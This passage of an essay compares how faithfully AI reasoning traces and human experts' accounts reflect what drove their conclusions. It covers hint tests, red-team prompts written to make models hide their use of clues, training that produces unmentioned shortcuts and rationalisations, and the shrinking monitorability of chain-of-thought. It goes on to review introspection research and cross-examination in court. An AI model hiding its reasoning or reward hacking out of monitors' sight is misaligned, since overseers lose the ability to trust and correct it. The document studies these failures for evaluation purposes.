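The standard behind this result is looser than Anthropic's. A trace passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. METR gives the example of a trace that includes a false statement about seeing a multiplication in a dream, but passes because the arithmetic that follows is correct. When METR required traces to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful even for hard clues. A false account of where a figure came from does little harm in a maths test, but in an expert's report the two sides may be arguing about exactly that.

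METR then tested whether someone reading the trace could tell that the model had used a clue. The detector was OpenAI's o3 model, which was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not. It did about as well on easy clues that the traces often failed to mention, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks odd without enough working to support it.

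These rates are impressive, but their value depends on how common the misconduct is. If one trace in a hundred relies on a hidden clue, then out of 10,000 traces the detector would correctly flag about 99 of the 100 that do and wrongly flag about 376 of the 9,900 that do not. Roughly four flags in five would be false alarms. The flags could still help a regulator decide which cases to rerun, but a flag alone would be poor evidence against anyone.

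METR also challenged its own result by having specialists from the security firm Gray Swan spend 119 hours writing prompts meant to make the models conceal how they used the clues. One prompt told the model to talk like a caveman who never thinks but feels answers from trees and stars. The model wrote about counting stars, but its trace still showed the remainders and subtractions. The prompts could make traces unfaithful on easy clues but not on hard ones, and they produced text so strange that the detector flagged it anyway. The specialists did not train a model to hide its reasoning, which might have worked better. METR had also instructed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

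The argument from need is convincing for misconduct that takes planning, such as designing a way to sabotage software over many steps, but much less convincing for hidden bias. METR itself says that a model could take a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV without leaving any sign in the trace. The lender's postcode and a request to find a client blameless are influences of the same kind, because a model doesn't need to work anything out to be swayed by them.

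The same reasoning may explain why Chen and colleagues, in the Anthropic study, found that models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions, where one might expect the trace to matter more. The hint was as easy to use on these questions as on easier ones, and using it saved the model more work.

### How training separates the text from the behaviour

A trace that is informative now may become less so with further training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by rewarding models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings fewer than 2 per cent of the traces mentioned them. Some contained invented justifications instead. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about which of four things increases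 cancer risk. The correct answer is obesity, but the hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. This is rationalisation, and it arose even though nobody had penalised the models for mentioning the hints. The reward depended only on the answer, so mentioning them did not increase it.

The researchers also trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting that a model with more use for its written reasoning would make that reasoning more faithful. Mention rates rose at first, by 63 per cent of their starting value on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another. They then levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent respectively, despite much more training.

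Pressure on the text itself can do more damage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure could, for example, be a penalty whenever the text mentions a shortcut. A model can avoid that penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, a failed attempt at the real task earns none, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 5. A shortcut then scores 5 if the model mentions it and 10 if it doesn't. Training will favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it unless the model can earn as much by doing the task properly.

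Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was improving.

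In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The evidence comes from one small run that did not contribute to any model Google released, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Developers may also produce the effect with a penalty that isn't aimed at shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks where they could cheat. Some runs included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from departing too far from how it wrote before training. The models in those runs learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the task. One plausible reason is that an ordinary-looking attempt resembles the model's earlier writing more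 closely than open talk of cheating does, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

A chain of thought that mentions no shortcuts may come from a model that takes none or from one whose training discouraged it from mentioning them. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing something about the training.

### What newer models can do without writing

The argument from need will also weaken as models improve, because it covers only tasks that a model cannot do without written steps. Britain's AI Security Institute has been measuring how quickly that set of tasks is shrinking. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models it had tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates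 of difficulty, and competition maths may not be typical of other work. Still, an increase of that size means that models no longer have to write out some calculations that they once did.

The institute's broader summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that let people check on models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

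In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a large team at OpenAI concludes that the same trend will continue, with models becoming harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. The team studied two abilities that could make traces less useful. The first, reasoning without writing, improves as models get better at predicting text in the first stage of training, and with some changes to their design. The second, controlling what goes into the trace, can grow with later training by trial and reward and with the use of text that other models have written. The team reaches its conclusion even though it calls both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that could leave something out of its trace may not do so.

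A model's ability to control its trace can also go unnoticed for some time. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, but that the test did not exist when Google released the model. Until it did, people reading the model's traces had no measurement of how easily the model could shape them.

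## Whether an expert's account matches what produced the judgment

Psychologists ran versions of the hint test on people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many such experiments, ran several more, and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. On their account, what feels like introspection is mostly a guess about what would plausibly have caused the judgment.

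### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

In their most famous experiment, an interviewer who claimed to be running a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

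In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and those who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it, although nearly all of them could still recall the word pairs.

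If people are only guessing at what influenced their judgments, a stranger should be able to guess as well as they can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with different versions of a job applicant's file, some of which mentioned that she was attractive or that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers rated her and then said how much each of five details had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a rating.

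Nisbett and Wilson compared the answers using the correlation *r*, which is 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The readers' explanations correlated with the strangers' guesses at 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were right about what affects a rating of intelligence, and their answers correlated with the true effects at 0.94 and 0.98. On whether the applicant was likeable, sympathetic or flexible, the readers' explanations correlated with the true effects at only −0.31 to 0.14, and the strangers did no better.

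Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. An engineer's explanation can fail this strict standard and still be useful. If any competent engineer would have given the same explanation, jurors learn something about engineering from it but little about how this engineer reached her opinion.

The experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The detergent result, like the result of a hint test, needs to be corrected for people who would have given the expected answer anyway. They made up about ten of every 20 students who gave that answer after learning the word pair, so "my mother uses Tide" may have been the true reason for half of them. Each of the low correlations in the job-applicant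 study was calculated from five details, too few to tell poor insight from moderate insight.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on more philosophical grounds that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper might know that she compared the weave of the stockings without knowing that their position made the last pair look better. This distinction may defend introspection, but it doesn't help an outsider. An applicant refused a loan because of her postcode has the same complaint whether the postcode was part of the lender's reasoning or only a cause of it.

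### Thinking aloud and looking back

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how the researcher asks for it. People can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, a small store that new thoughts can overwrite within seconds. Someone thinking aloud voices what is there, while someone who answers later has to retrieve it from long-term memory and may fail. If the question is about something they never attended to, they have nothing to retrieve and must infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the inaccurate reports other researchers had found.

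They also reread an older experiment that sceptics liked to cite. In 1931 Norman Maier gave people a problem they could solve by making a pendulum, and hinted at the solution by setting a cord swinging. People who said the solution had come to them in a single step, and so had little to report, did not remember the hint. Everyone who described more than one step did report it.

On this theory, a report written weeks after a site visit is less reliable than thinking aloud. A chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud, since the model writes it before the answer. The resemblance is limited, though, because training can reward a model for leaving things out.

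The theory also raises a particular problem for experts' accounts of their reasoning. Ericsson and Simon cite evidence that practice makes a mental process faster and leaves fewer intermediate steps in memory, until only the result remains. Chess grandmasters, for example, often do not voice the information that leads them directly to a move. An engineer who recognises a dangerous balcony at a glance may therefore be less able than a trainee to say what alarmed her, and she will have to reconstruct her reasons when she writes them down. The problem is smaller when the work leaves a record, such as a load calculation.

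### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people can explain decisions they never made. They asked 120 people to look at pairs of photographs of women's faces and choose the more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for the supposed choice, and one man praised earrings that the woman he had chosen was not wearing.

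Psychologists call this choice blindness. *People confabulate with high confidence* notes that later experiments extended it to economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

People who explain a choice they didn't make can't be describing what produced it, so these explanations are unfaithful. Johansson and colleagues found them hard to distinguish from explanations of genuine choices, so an outsider can't treat fluency and detail as signs that an account is faithful. This doesn't show that people are wrong about their genuine choices. A preference between two strangers' faces is also easy to forget, whereas an engineer would presumably notice if her own report stated the opposite conclusion.

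### Policy capturing

Researchers use policy capturing to estimate what drives a professional's judgments without relying on the professional's own account. They give a doctor, for example, many cases in which the relevant facts vary independently, and use regression to estimate how much each fact affected the doctor's decisions. The doctor then says how much weight each fact had, and the researchers compare the stated weights with the estimated ones to see whether the doctor knows what drove the decisions.

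Suppose a doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how likely she is to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to four patients.

| Patient | High cholesterol | Family history of heart disease | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 20 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 72 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 26 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 74 |

Let *c* be 1 for a patient with high cholesterol and 0 otherwise, and let *f* do the same for family history. Regression finds the weights that bring this equation closest to the ratings:

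rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*c* + *b*₂*f*

Because the cases are balanced, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are each the difference between two averages. The two patients with high cholesterol average 73 and the other two average 23, so *b*₁ is 50. The two with a family history average 50 and the other two average 46, so *b*₂ is 4. With *b*₀ at 21, the equation comes within one point of every rating.

Suppose the doctor says she gave cholesterol a weight of 9 out of 10 and family history a weight of 7. By her account, family history mattered almost four-fifths as much as cholesterol, but in her ratings it mattered only 8 per cent as much. She isn't necessarily lying, because family history is a risk factor and she may have thought about it every time.

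Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, did this with family doctors around Plymouth, England. Each doctor rated the same 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts, and afterwards scored how much each fact had influenced them. For six of the 13 facts, the table compares the number of doctors who said the fact made them more likely to prescribe with the number whose ratings showed a statistically significant effect in that direction.

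| Fact about the patient | Said it raised the chance of a prescription (of 34 doctors) | Ratings showed that it did (of 33 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Wanting the treatment | 27 | 16 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |

On average, the doctors said they had used about ten of the 13 facts, while the regressions detected an effect from about four. The true gap is probably smaller, because a regression on 130 cases will often miss a weak effect. Some doctors, for example, may have given family history a little weight that the regression did not detect. The patients were also imaginary, and only about a quarter of the doctors the researchers approached took part.

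The doctors' errors were mostly claims that a fact had influenced them when it hadn't, so such a claim was not a reliable sign of influence. They were usually right when they said a fact had made no difference. The models in hint tests made the opposite error, leaving out real influences. Part of this contrast comes from the questions, because the doctors were given a list of 13 facts and the models had to mention the hint unprompted.

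The doctors were often candid about a factor one might expect them to hide, which was whether the patient smoked. By their ratings, 11 were less likely to treat smokers, and 19 said this was their policy. Some argued that smoking was the greater danger and made the drug a waste of money, and others asked why they should help someone who would not help themselves. People can evidently disclose a controversial influence when they know about it and think it justified.

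Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors were medically relevant but found it too hard to combine so many of them in their heads. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's earlier prediction about professionals. They noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had shown at least some knowledge of how they weighted different factors, and attributed this to training. They thought such people remember and report the rules they learned, so their reports are accurate as long as they follow those rules.

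*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) offers a related explanation. The weights doctors said they gave to information resembled the pattern of what they looked at more than the pattern of what they used. A doctor who has read about a patient's family history can sincerely remember considering it, even if it didn't change the judgment. Harries also tested whether the regression method alone explained the gap between the stated weights and the information used, and rejected that idea.

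In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own treatment policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They recognised their stated policies no better than the policies researchers had derived from their decisions. An outsider who wants to predict a doctor's next prescription has no obvious reason to prefer the doctor's stated policy to the derived one.

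### Better results from ordinary choices

Recent experiments are much more favourable to human self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that studies in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated it because they assumed that everyone scores every attribute and adds up the results. Many people use shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. Only 40 per cent of participants in the new experiments used the full method, and the researchers fitted a suitable model to each person.

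Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the weights they reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and 0.57 in one on films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but without them the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

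The participants also met Nisbett and Wilson's standard. Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants evidently knew something that their choices didn't show, though they might have been remembering earlier decisions rather than observing the process directly.

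These results make it hard to argue that people are generally ignorant of their reasons. They give less support to the Plymouth doctors' accounts of their own judgments, because the doctors had a harder task. Someone choosing a home is expressing a preference, while a doctor is trying to combine medical risks correctly and has learned from textbooks what should count. Morris and colleagues had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

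Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's scores on self-insight questionnaires did not predict it. Jurors therefore have little reason to put more trust in the account of an expert who seems self-aware.

### Context and the side that pays

Policy capturing can test only the facts a researcher thinks to vary. In legal work, the most worrying influences are often facts that should not be in the case file, such as a suspect's confession or the identity of the client.

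In 2006 Itiel Dror and David Charlton came close to rerunning human experts on the same evidence. They gave six experienced fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had already judged years before in real cases, without telling them so. Half the pairs came with a claim about the suspect, such as that he had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners reversed their earlier decisions on four of the 24 pairs with such a claim and two of the 24 without one. Four of the six examiners reversed at least one decision.

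The difference between four and two is too small to prove much about context, and the two reversals without a story show that some inconsistency occurs anyway. The design is more informative than the totals because examiners justify a match by pointing to details of the ridges, and the ridges had not changed. At least some of the time, then, the details an examiner could cite were not enough to determine the conclusion.

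There is stronger evidence that experts lean towards whoever hires them. Court records can't settle the question because lawyers look for experts who already favour their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

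According to Big Think, the experts all scored the same four historical cases. They used a psychopathy checklist and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will offend again. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had. Since the files were identical and the experts had not chosen their side, the difference must have come from their belief about who hired them.

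These experts could have disclosed their exposure to the influence, by naming the client or saying that they had heard about a confession, but they could not have said how much it had affected their scores, because each had scored the files from only one side. A reader cannot tell from a psychopathy score of 31 whether loyalty to the prosecution added three points to it.

Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* distinguishes this kind of bias from deliberate slanting, which breaks professional rules and which an expert could admit to. Most of Murrie's participants seem not to have suspected that they were biased. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the researchers later sent them the scores to compare. When asked who was most vulnerable to such bias, public employees named private practitioners, and older and younger experts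 named each other.

An expert's sincere denial of bias is therefore poor evidence that there was none. Disclosing exposure to potentially biasing information is more useful, because others can act on the disclosure. A laboratory that knows a confession might sway its examiners can keep the confession from them.

### Models with known weights

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models, which allows a rough comparison with people. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used policy capturing on four families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software tools that differed on four attributes, and said which attribute had mattered most. Attribute weights fitted to one set of problems predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices in another. In 61.0 per cent of cases, the model named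 the attribute that those weights identified as decisive, compared with about 25 per cent expected from random naming.

Some of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In others, the researchers could check which account was better by removing an attribute and asking the model again. Across 314 mismatches, the choice changed 59.2 per cent of the time when they removed the attribute identified from the fitted weights, and 36.0 per cent of the time when they removed the one the model had named.

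Fitted weights are still estimates. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, reduced this uncertainty by giving models weights that the researchers had chosen. They invented 100 characters and gave each a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Each decision involved five attributes, each weighted by a random number between −100 and 100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one, and common sense could not predict his preferences.

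The researchers then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never included the weights. In 5,000 new choices, both models followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations that did not include their earlier choices, the models then reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

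The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions of the models that had not been trained on the choices, it was 0.10 and −0.01. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlations for new characters from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

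Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the human figure of about 0.80 from Morris's experiments, and suggest that the two are similar. The figures are not quite comparable, because Morris and colleagues averaged each person's correlation, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the characters' attributes into one correlation. The closest equivalents in Morris and colleagues' pooled data were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. Compared with those figures, the untrained models were near the bottom of the human range and the trained ones were at the top.

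The models also had an easier standard to beat, because Morris's observers saw every choice a participant had made, while the comparison models had never seen the choices they had to describe. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. Training on the choices may have taught the models to describe the matching preferences as well. That is acceptable to an outsider if the reports remain accurate, but the researchers tested only decisions that involve weighing attributes, and both models date from 2024.

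There is no simple way to train human experts on correct reports. The researchers could do this with a model because they knew the right answers, but nobody knows how much each factor really counted in an engineer's opinion. A developer could plant preferences in a model, train it to report them, and hope that it also gets better at reporting the preferences that matter to customers and regulators. The results for new characters are some evidence that the improvement can carry over.

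Both experiments asked about attributes the researchers had listed, so they tested whether people and models can report an influence when someone names it. Such a list would not have included the position of the stockings, a suspect's confession, the identity of the client or an instruction to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". A person who can say accurately how much she cared about the kitchen may still have no idea how much a fee affected her reading of the service invoices.

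## What cross-examination finds and misses in expert testimony

An expert may not know how much her fee influenced her opinion, but she can still say how much she was paid, what she read and whom she talked to. American civil procedure gives her opponents several chances to ask about these facts, and they can use what they learn from each one in the next.

### From the written report to the rival expert

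Suppose a lorry falls through the deck of an old bridge and its owner sues the town. The town hires an engineer, who concludes that the bridge was sound and the lorry was overloaded. In federal court, her written report must list the facts and data she considered, her pay, her publications from the past ten years and the cases in which she has testified in the past four years. The owner's lawyers can compare her data with the town's files, and may find that she used measurements of only three of the bridge's four girders. They can also use the list of cases to find transcripts of her earlier testimony, in which she may have told a court that nobody should call a bridge sound without measuring every girder.

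They can then question her at a deposition, normally for up to seven hours. No jury is present, so they can risk open questions, such as who decided which girders to measure. If she changes her account at trial, they can read the earlier version to the jury. The lawyers in Houston obtained Autenrieth's chat logs at the deposition stage.

Before trial, the owner can ask the judge to exclude the expert's opinion under Rule 702, the federal rule that requires experts to use reliable methods. If she estimated the lorry's weight from a photograph, for instance, his lawyers can argue that nobody knows how often such estimates are right.

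If the judge lets her testify, the lawyers cross-examine her, mostly with leading questions, which suggest their own answers, such as "You never measured the fourth girder, did you?" They try to ask only questions whose answers they already know, so a good cross-examination largely presents what the earlier stages turned up. The owner can also call his own engineer. Cross-examination can establish that the town's expert never looked for a fatigue crack, but another expert is usually needed to explain how a crack could have brought down the deck under a legal load.

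Even a damaging omission may not show how an expert reached her opinion. If an engineer leaves out the most corroded girder, jurors may suspect that she chose her conclusion first, but she could also have left it out through carelessness.

### Wigmore's claim

John Henry Wigmore, the most influential American writer on the law of evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) cites three cases in which Supreme Court justices repeated the phrase.

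The Court relied on the same idea in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of a morning sickness drug that the mothers had taken. Lower courts rejected the evidence of their eight experts because it rested on methods that other scientists did not generally accept. The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer the only test, and made trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. It expected vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction on the burden of proof to protect jurors from any "shaky but admissible evidence" that still reached them. Instruction on the burden of proof can do little to expose bad science, because knowing how sure they must be doesn't help jurors recognise a flawed study.

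In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors proved that a substance was cocaine by submitting sworn certificates from laboratory analysts who never appeared in court. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this violated the defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. It reasoned that cross-examination could expose an incompetent analyst as well as a dishonest one. The Court accepted that there might be better ways to check a laboratory test, but held that the Constitution guarantees this one. It cited Garrett and Neufeld's *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009) to show that forensic evidence needed such scrutiny. That study gives much stronger support to the Court's concern about forensic evidence than to its view that cross-examination can expose bad analysts.

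### Trials that convicted innocent people

Garrett and Neufeld read transcripts from the trials of 137 people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 82 of the trials, or 60 per cent, at least one forensic analyst for the prosecution drew conclusions that the data could not support. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts in 25 states, so the problem was not limited to a few analysts.

One of the 137 was Gary Dotson, who was convicted of rape in 1979. An analyst testified that Dotson and the source of the semen both had type B blood, which is found in 11 per cent of white people. He didn't tell the jury that the victim was also type B and that the sample contained her fluids. The type B substances could all have been hers, and they could have masked the attacker's blood type.

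Goldman's ratio for weighing an expert's opinion measures how much this mattered. If 11 per cent of other men would have produced the same result, it was about nine times as likely with Dotson as the source as with another man (1 / 0.11). If, as Garrett and Neufeld conclude, the test gave no information about the attacker, the correct ratio was 1. A question about the victim's blood type could have exposed the error, but only a lawyer who knew about masking would have thought to ask it.

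Some errors needed less expertise to spot. At Perry Mitchell's trial, the analyst took a blood characteristic found in 35 per cent of people and halved the figure to 17.5 per cent because the attacker was a man, although the characteristic is equally common in both sexes. At Timothy Durham's trial, an analyst said that about 5 per cent of people had hair of a particular reddish-yellow hue, although nobody had collected data on how common such hair was.

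Defence lawyers rarely questioned analysts about the invalid claims. They called their own experts in only 19 of the trials, partly because courts often refuse to pay for them. Those experts all testified properly and often pointed out flaws in the prosecution's evidence.

A good opposing expert did not always prevent a conviction. Gerald Davis's expert, who received $100 for his work, testified that it was an "absolute medical certainty" that the semen was not Davis's. The jury still convicted Davis, and West Virginia's highest court upheld the conviction, noting the prosecution analyst's theory that bacteria had caused a false reading.

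A prosecutor can also misstate a witness's truthful answer to the jury, and the judge may not correct it. At Drew Whitley's trial, the judge asked the analyst whether she could say that the hairs in evidence were his, and she agreed that she could not. The prosecutor then told the jury that she had no doubt they were. When Whitley's lawyer objected, the judge was unsure what the analyst had said and told the jurors to rely on their own memories.

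Garrett and Neufeld looked only at trials that had convicted innocent people, mostly of rape and mostly in the 1980s. If a lawyer exposed an analyst's errors and the jury acquitted, the case could not appear in their sample. Their figure of 60 per cent therefore does not measure how often forensic testimony is invalid in general, and the study cannot show how often cross-examination fails. They also do not claim that the testimony caused the convictions, although the Supreme Court cited them as if they did. Their transcripts do show that elementary errors could go unchallenged in trials for rape and murder, where defendants had strong reasons to challenge them.

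A later review covered cases whether or not the defendant had been shown to be innocent. In 2012, after several exonerations of people convicted partly on hair evidence, the US Justice Department and the FBI began re-examining old cases in which FBI examiners had compared hairs under a microscope. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*, by April 2015 they had reviewed 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped incriminate the defendant, and found erroneous statements in 257, or 96 per cent. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences. The reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases, and nine of the 35 had already been executed.

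Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) explains the main errors. Some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, which a microscope cannot establish. Others, as in Durham's case, gave the odds of a match without any data to calculate them.

These errors do not mean the defendants were innocent. The review also counted examiners' statements without assessing defence lawyers' questions, so it is only indirect evidence about cross-examination. Still, the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 examiners gave erroneous testimony or submitted erroneous reports. If defence lawyers had regularly exposed such claims in front of juries, it is hard to believe that nearly every examiner would have kept making them.

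### What jurors do with the answers

Even if the lawyer asks the right question, jurors have to understand why the answer matters. Psychologists have used mock trials to test whether they do.

Cross-examination might make jurors more sensitive to the quality of a study, or it might only make them more sceptical. Suppose jurors give a sound study and a flawed one 70 out of 100 each. If cross-examination lowers the flawed study's score to 40 and leaves the sound one's at 70, the jurors have become more sensitive to quality. If it lowers both scores to 50, they have only become more sceptical, and will reject good experts along with bad ones. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to vary both the quality of the science and the kind of questioning.

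Austin describes two experiments of this kind. In 1999 Kovera and colleagues had students play jurors in a sexual harassment case. In some versions of the case the expert's study measured what it was supposed to, and in others it did so poorly. A lawyer questioned her about either her research methods or her qualifications. Questions about her methods did not help the mock jurors tell the good study from the bad one. They relied instead on simpler cues, such as whether its participants were students or workers.

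Cross-examination worked better in the second experiment, which Austin and Kovera published in 2015. This time the expert described research on eyewitnesses with or without a control group, meaning participants who do not receive the treatment under study and serve as a comparison. When the lawyer attacked the expert's credentials, students rated the research highly whether or not it had a control group. When the lawyer asked detailed questions about the methods, they rated the flawed research lower. Austin cautions that a missing control group is one of the easier flaws for a layperson to grasp, and that psychology students may already have learned about them.

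A harder test used jurors from outside the university. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises the experiment, in which Chorn and Kovera (2019) showed 192 mock jurors a simulated civil trial. A psychologist had measured a child's intelligence. In one version, her test gave less consistent results than it should have. In another, she knew what result to expect, which could have influenced her scoring. In the scientifically informed cross-examination, she admitted that her expectations could have made the result invalid. The questioning still did not help jurors judge either problem. Austin, who reports an earlier account of the same experiment, adds that it made no difference whether a lawyer or a judge asked the questions.

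This is close to what Hardwig predicted, because the expert conceded the point and the jurors did not know how to interpret the concession. But the researchers divided the 192 jurors among several versions of the trial, so they could have missed a small benefit.

Lawyers also have trouble exposing flawed research. Chorn and Kovera asked 95 of them to read about the same intelligence test and write questions for the expert. The lawyers rated the inconsistent test lower, but did not write questions that would have exposed the inconsistency. In an earlier study, which Kovera describes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, 95 per cent of lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude an opposing expert, whatever the quality of her research. A judge can therefore learn very little about the science from such a motion. Research quality also did not affect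 whether the judges in these experiments admitted the testimony.

Some questions unfairly damage an expert's credibility. Austin cites an experiment by Kassin and colleagues (1990) in which a lawyer opened with a question that attacked an expert's credibility. Students rated the expert as less credible even if she denied the accusation or the lawyer withdrew the question.

Questions about fees can have a similar effect. In a study by Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), mock jurors were less convinced by an expert who earned a lot and testified often, but only when the testimony was full of technical language and hard to follow. Jurors who can't assess an argument have some reason to consider the fee, given the evidence that experts tend to favor whoever hires them. But a sound expert may charge the same fee as an unsound one, so jurors can't tell from the fee alone which they are hearing.

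Questions about what an expert knew before reaching a conclusion come closer to testing faithfulness. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations*, gave jurors at a county courthouse a hypothetical case that depended on an expert's analysis of a bite mark. The jurors found the expert less credible when a lawyer had questioned him about the subjectivity of his judgment and his exposure to unnecessary information that might have biased him. People don't need scientific training to see why such exposure matters, but it is harder to know how far to discount the opinion, since an expert who has heard about a confession may still be right about the bite mark.

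The Court's other safeguard, the opposing expert, has had mixed results. When Levett and Kovera added one to mock trials, jurors tended to doubt both experts, whether or not the first had presented good research. In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, the opposing expert did help jurors tell good research from bad, by using a visual demonstration to explain how each flaw undermined the conclusion. Kovera, who also testifies as an expert, has since persuaded a judge to let her explain a statistical point with slides.

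In *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2009), Salerno and McCauley played a civil trial with one strong expert and one weak one to 55 students, half of whom also heard cross-examination. Those students rated the weak expert as less credible. But as Austin points out, the lawyers attacked the weak expert's methods and the strong expert's credibility. An attack on methods might have hurt a strong expert just as much.

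### What hostile questions do to a witness

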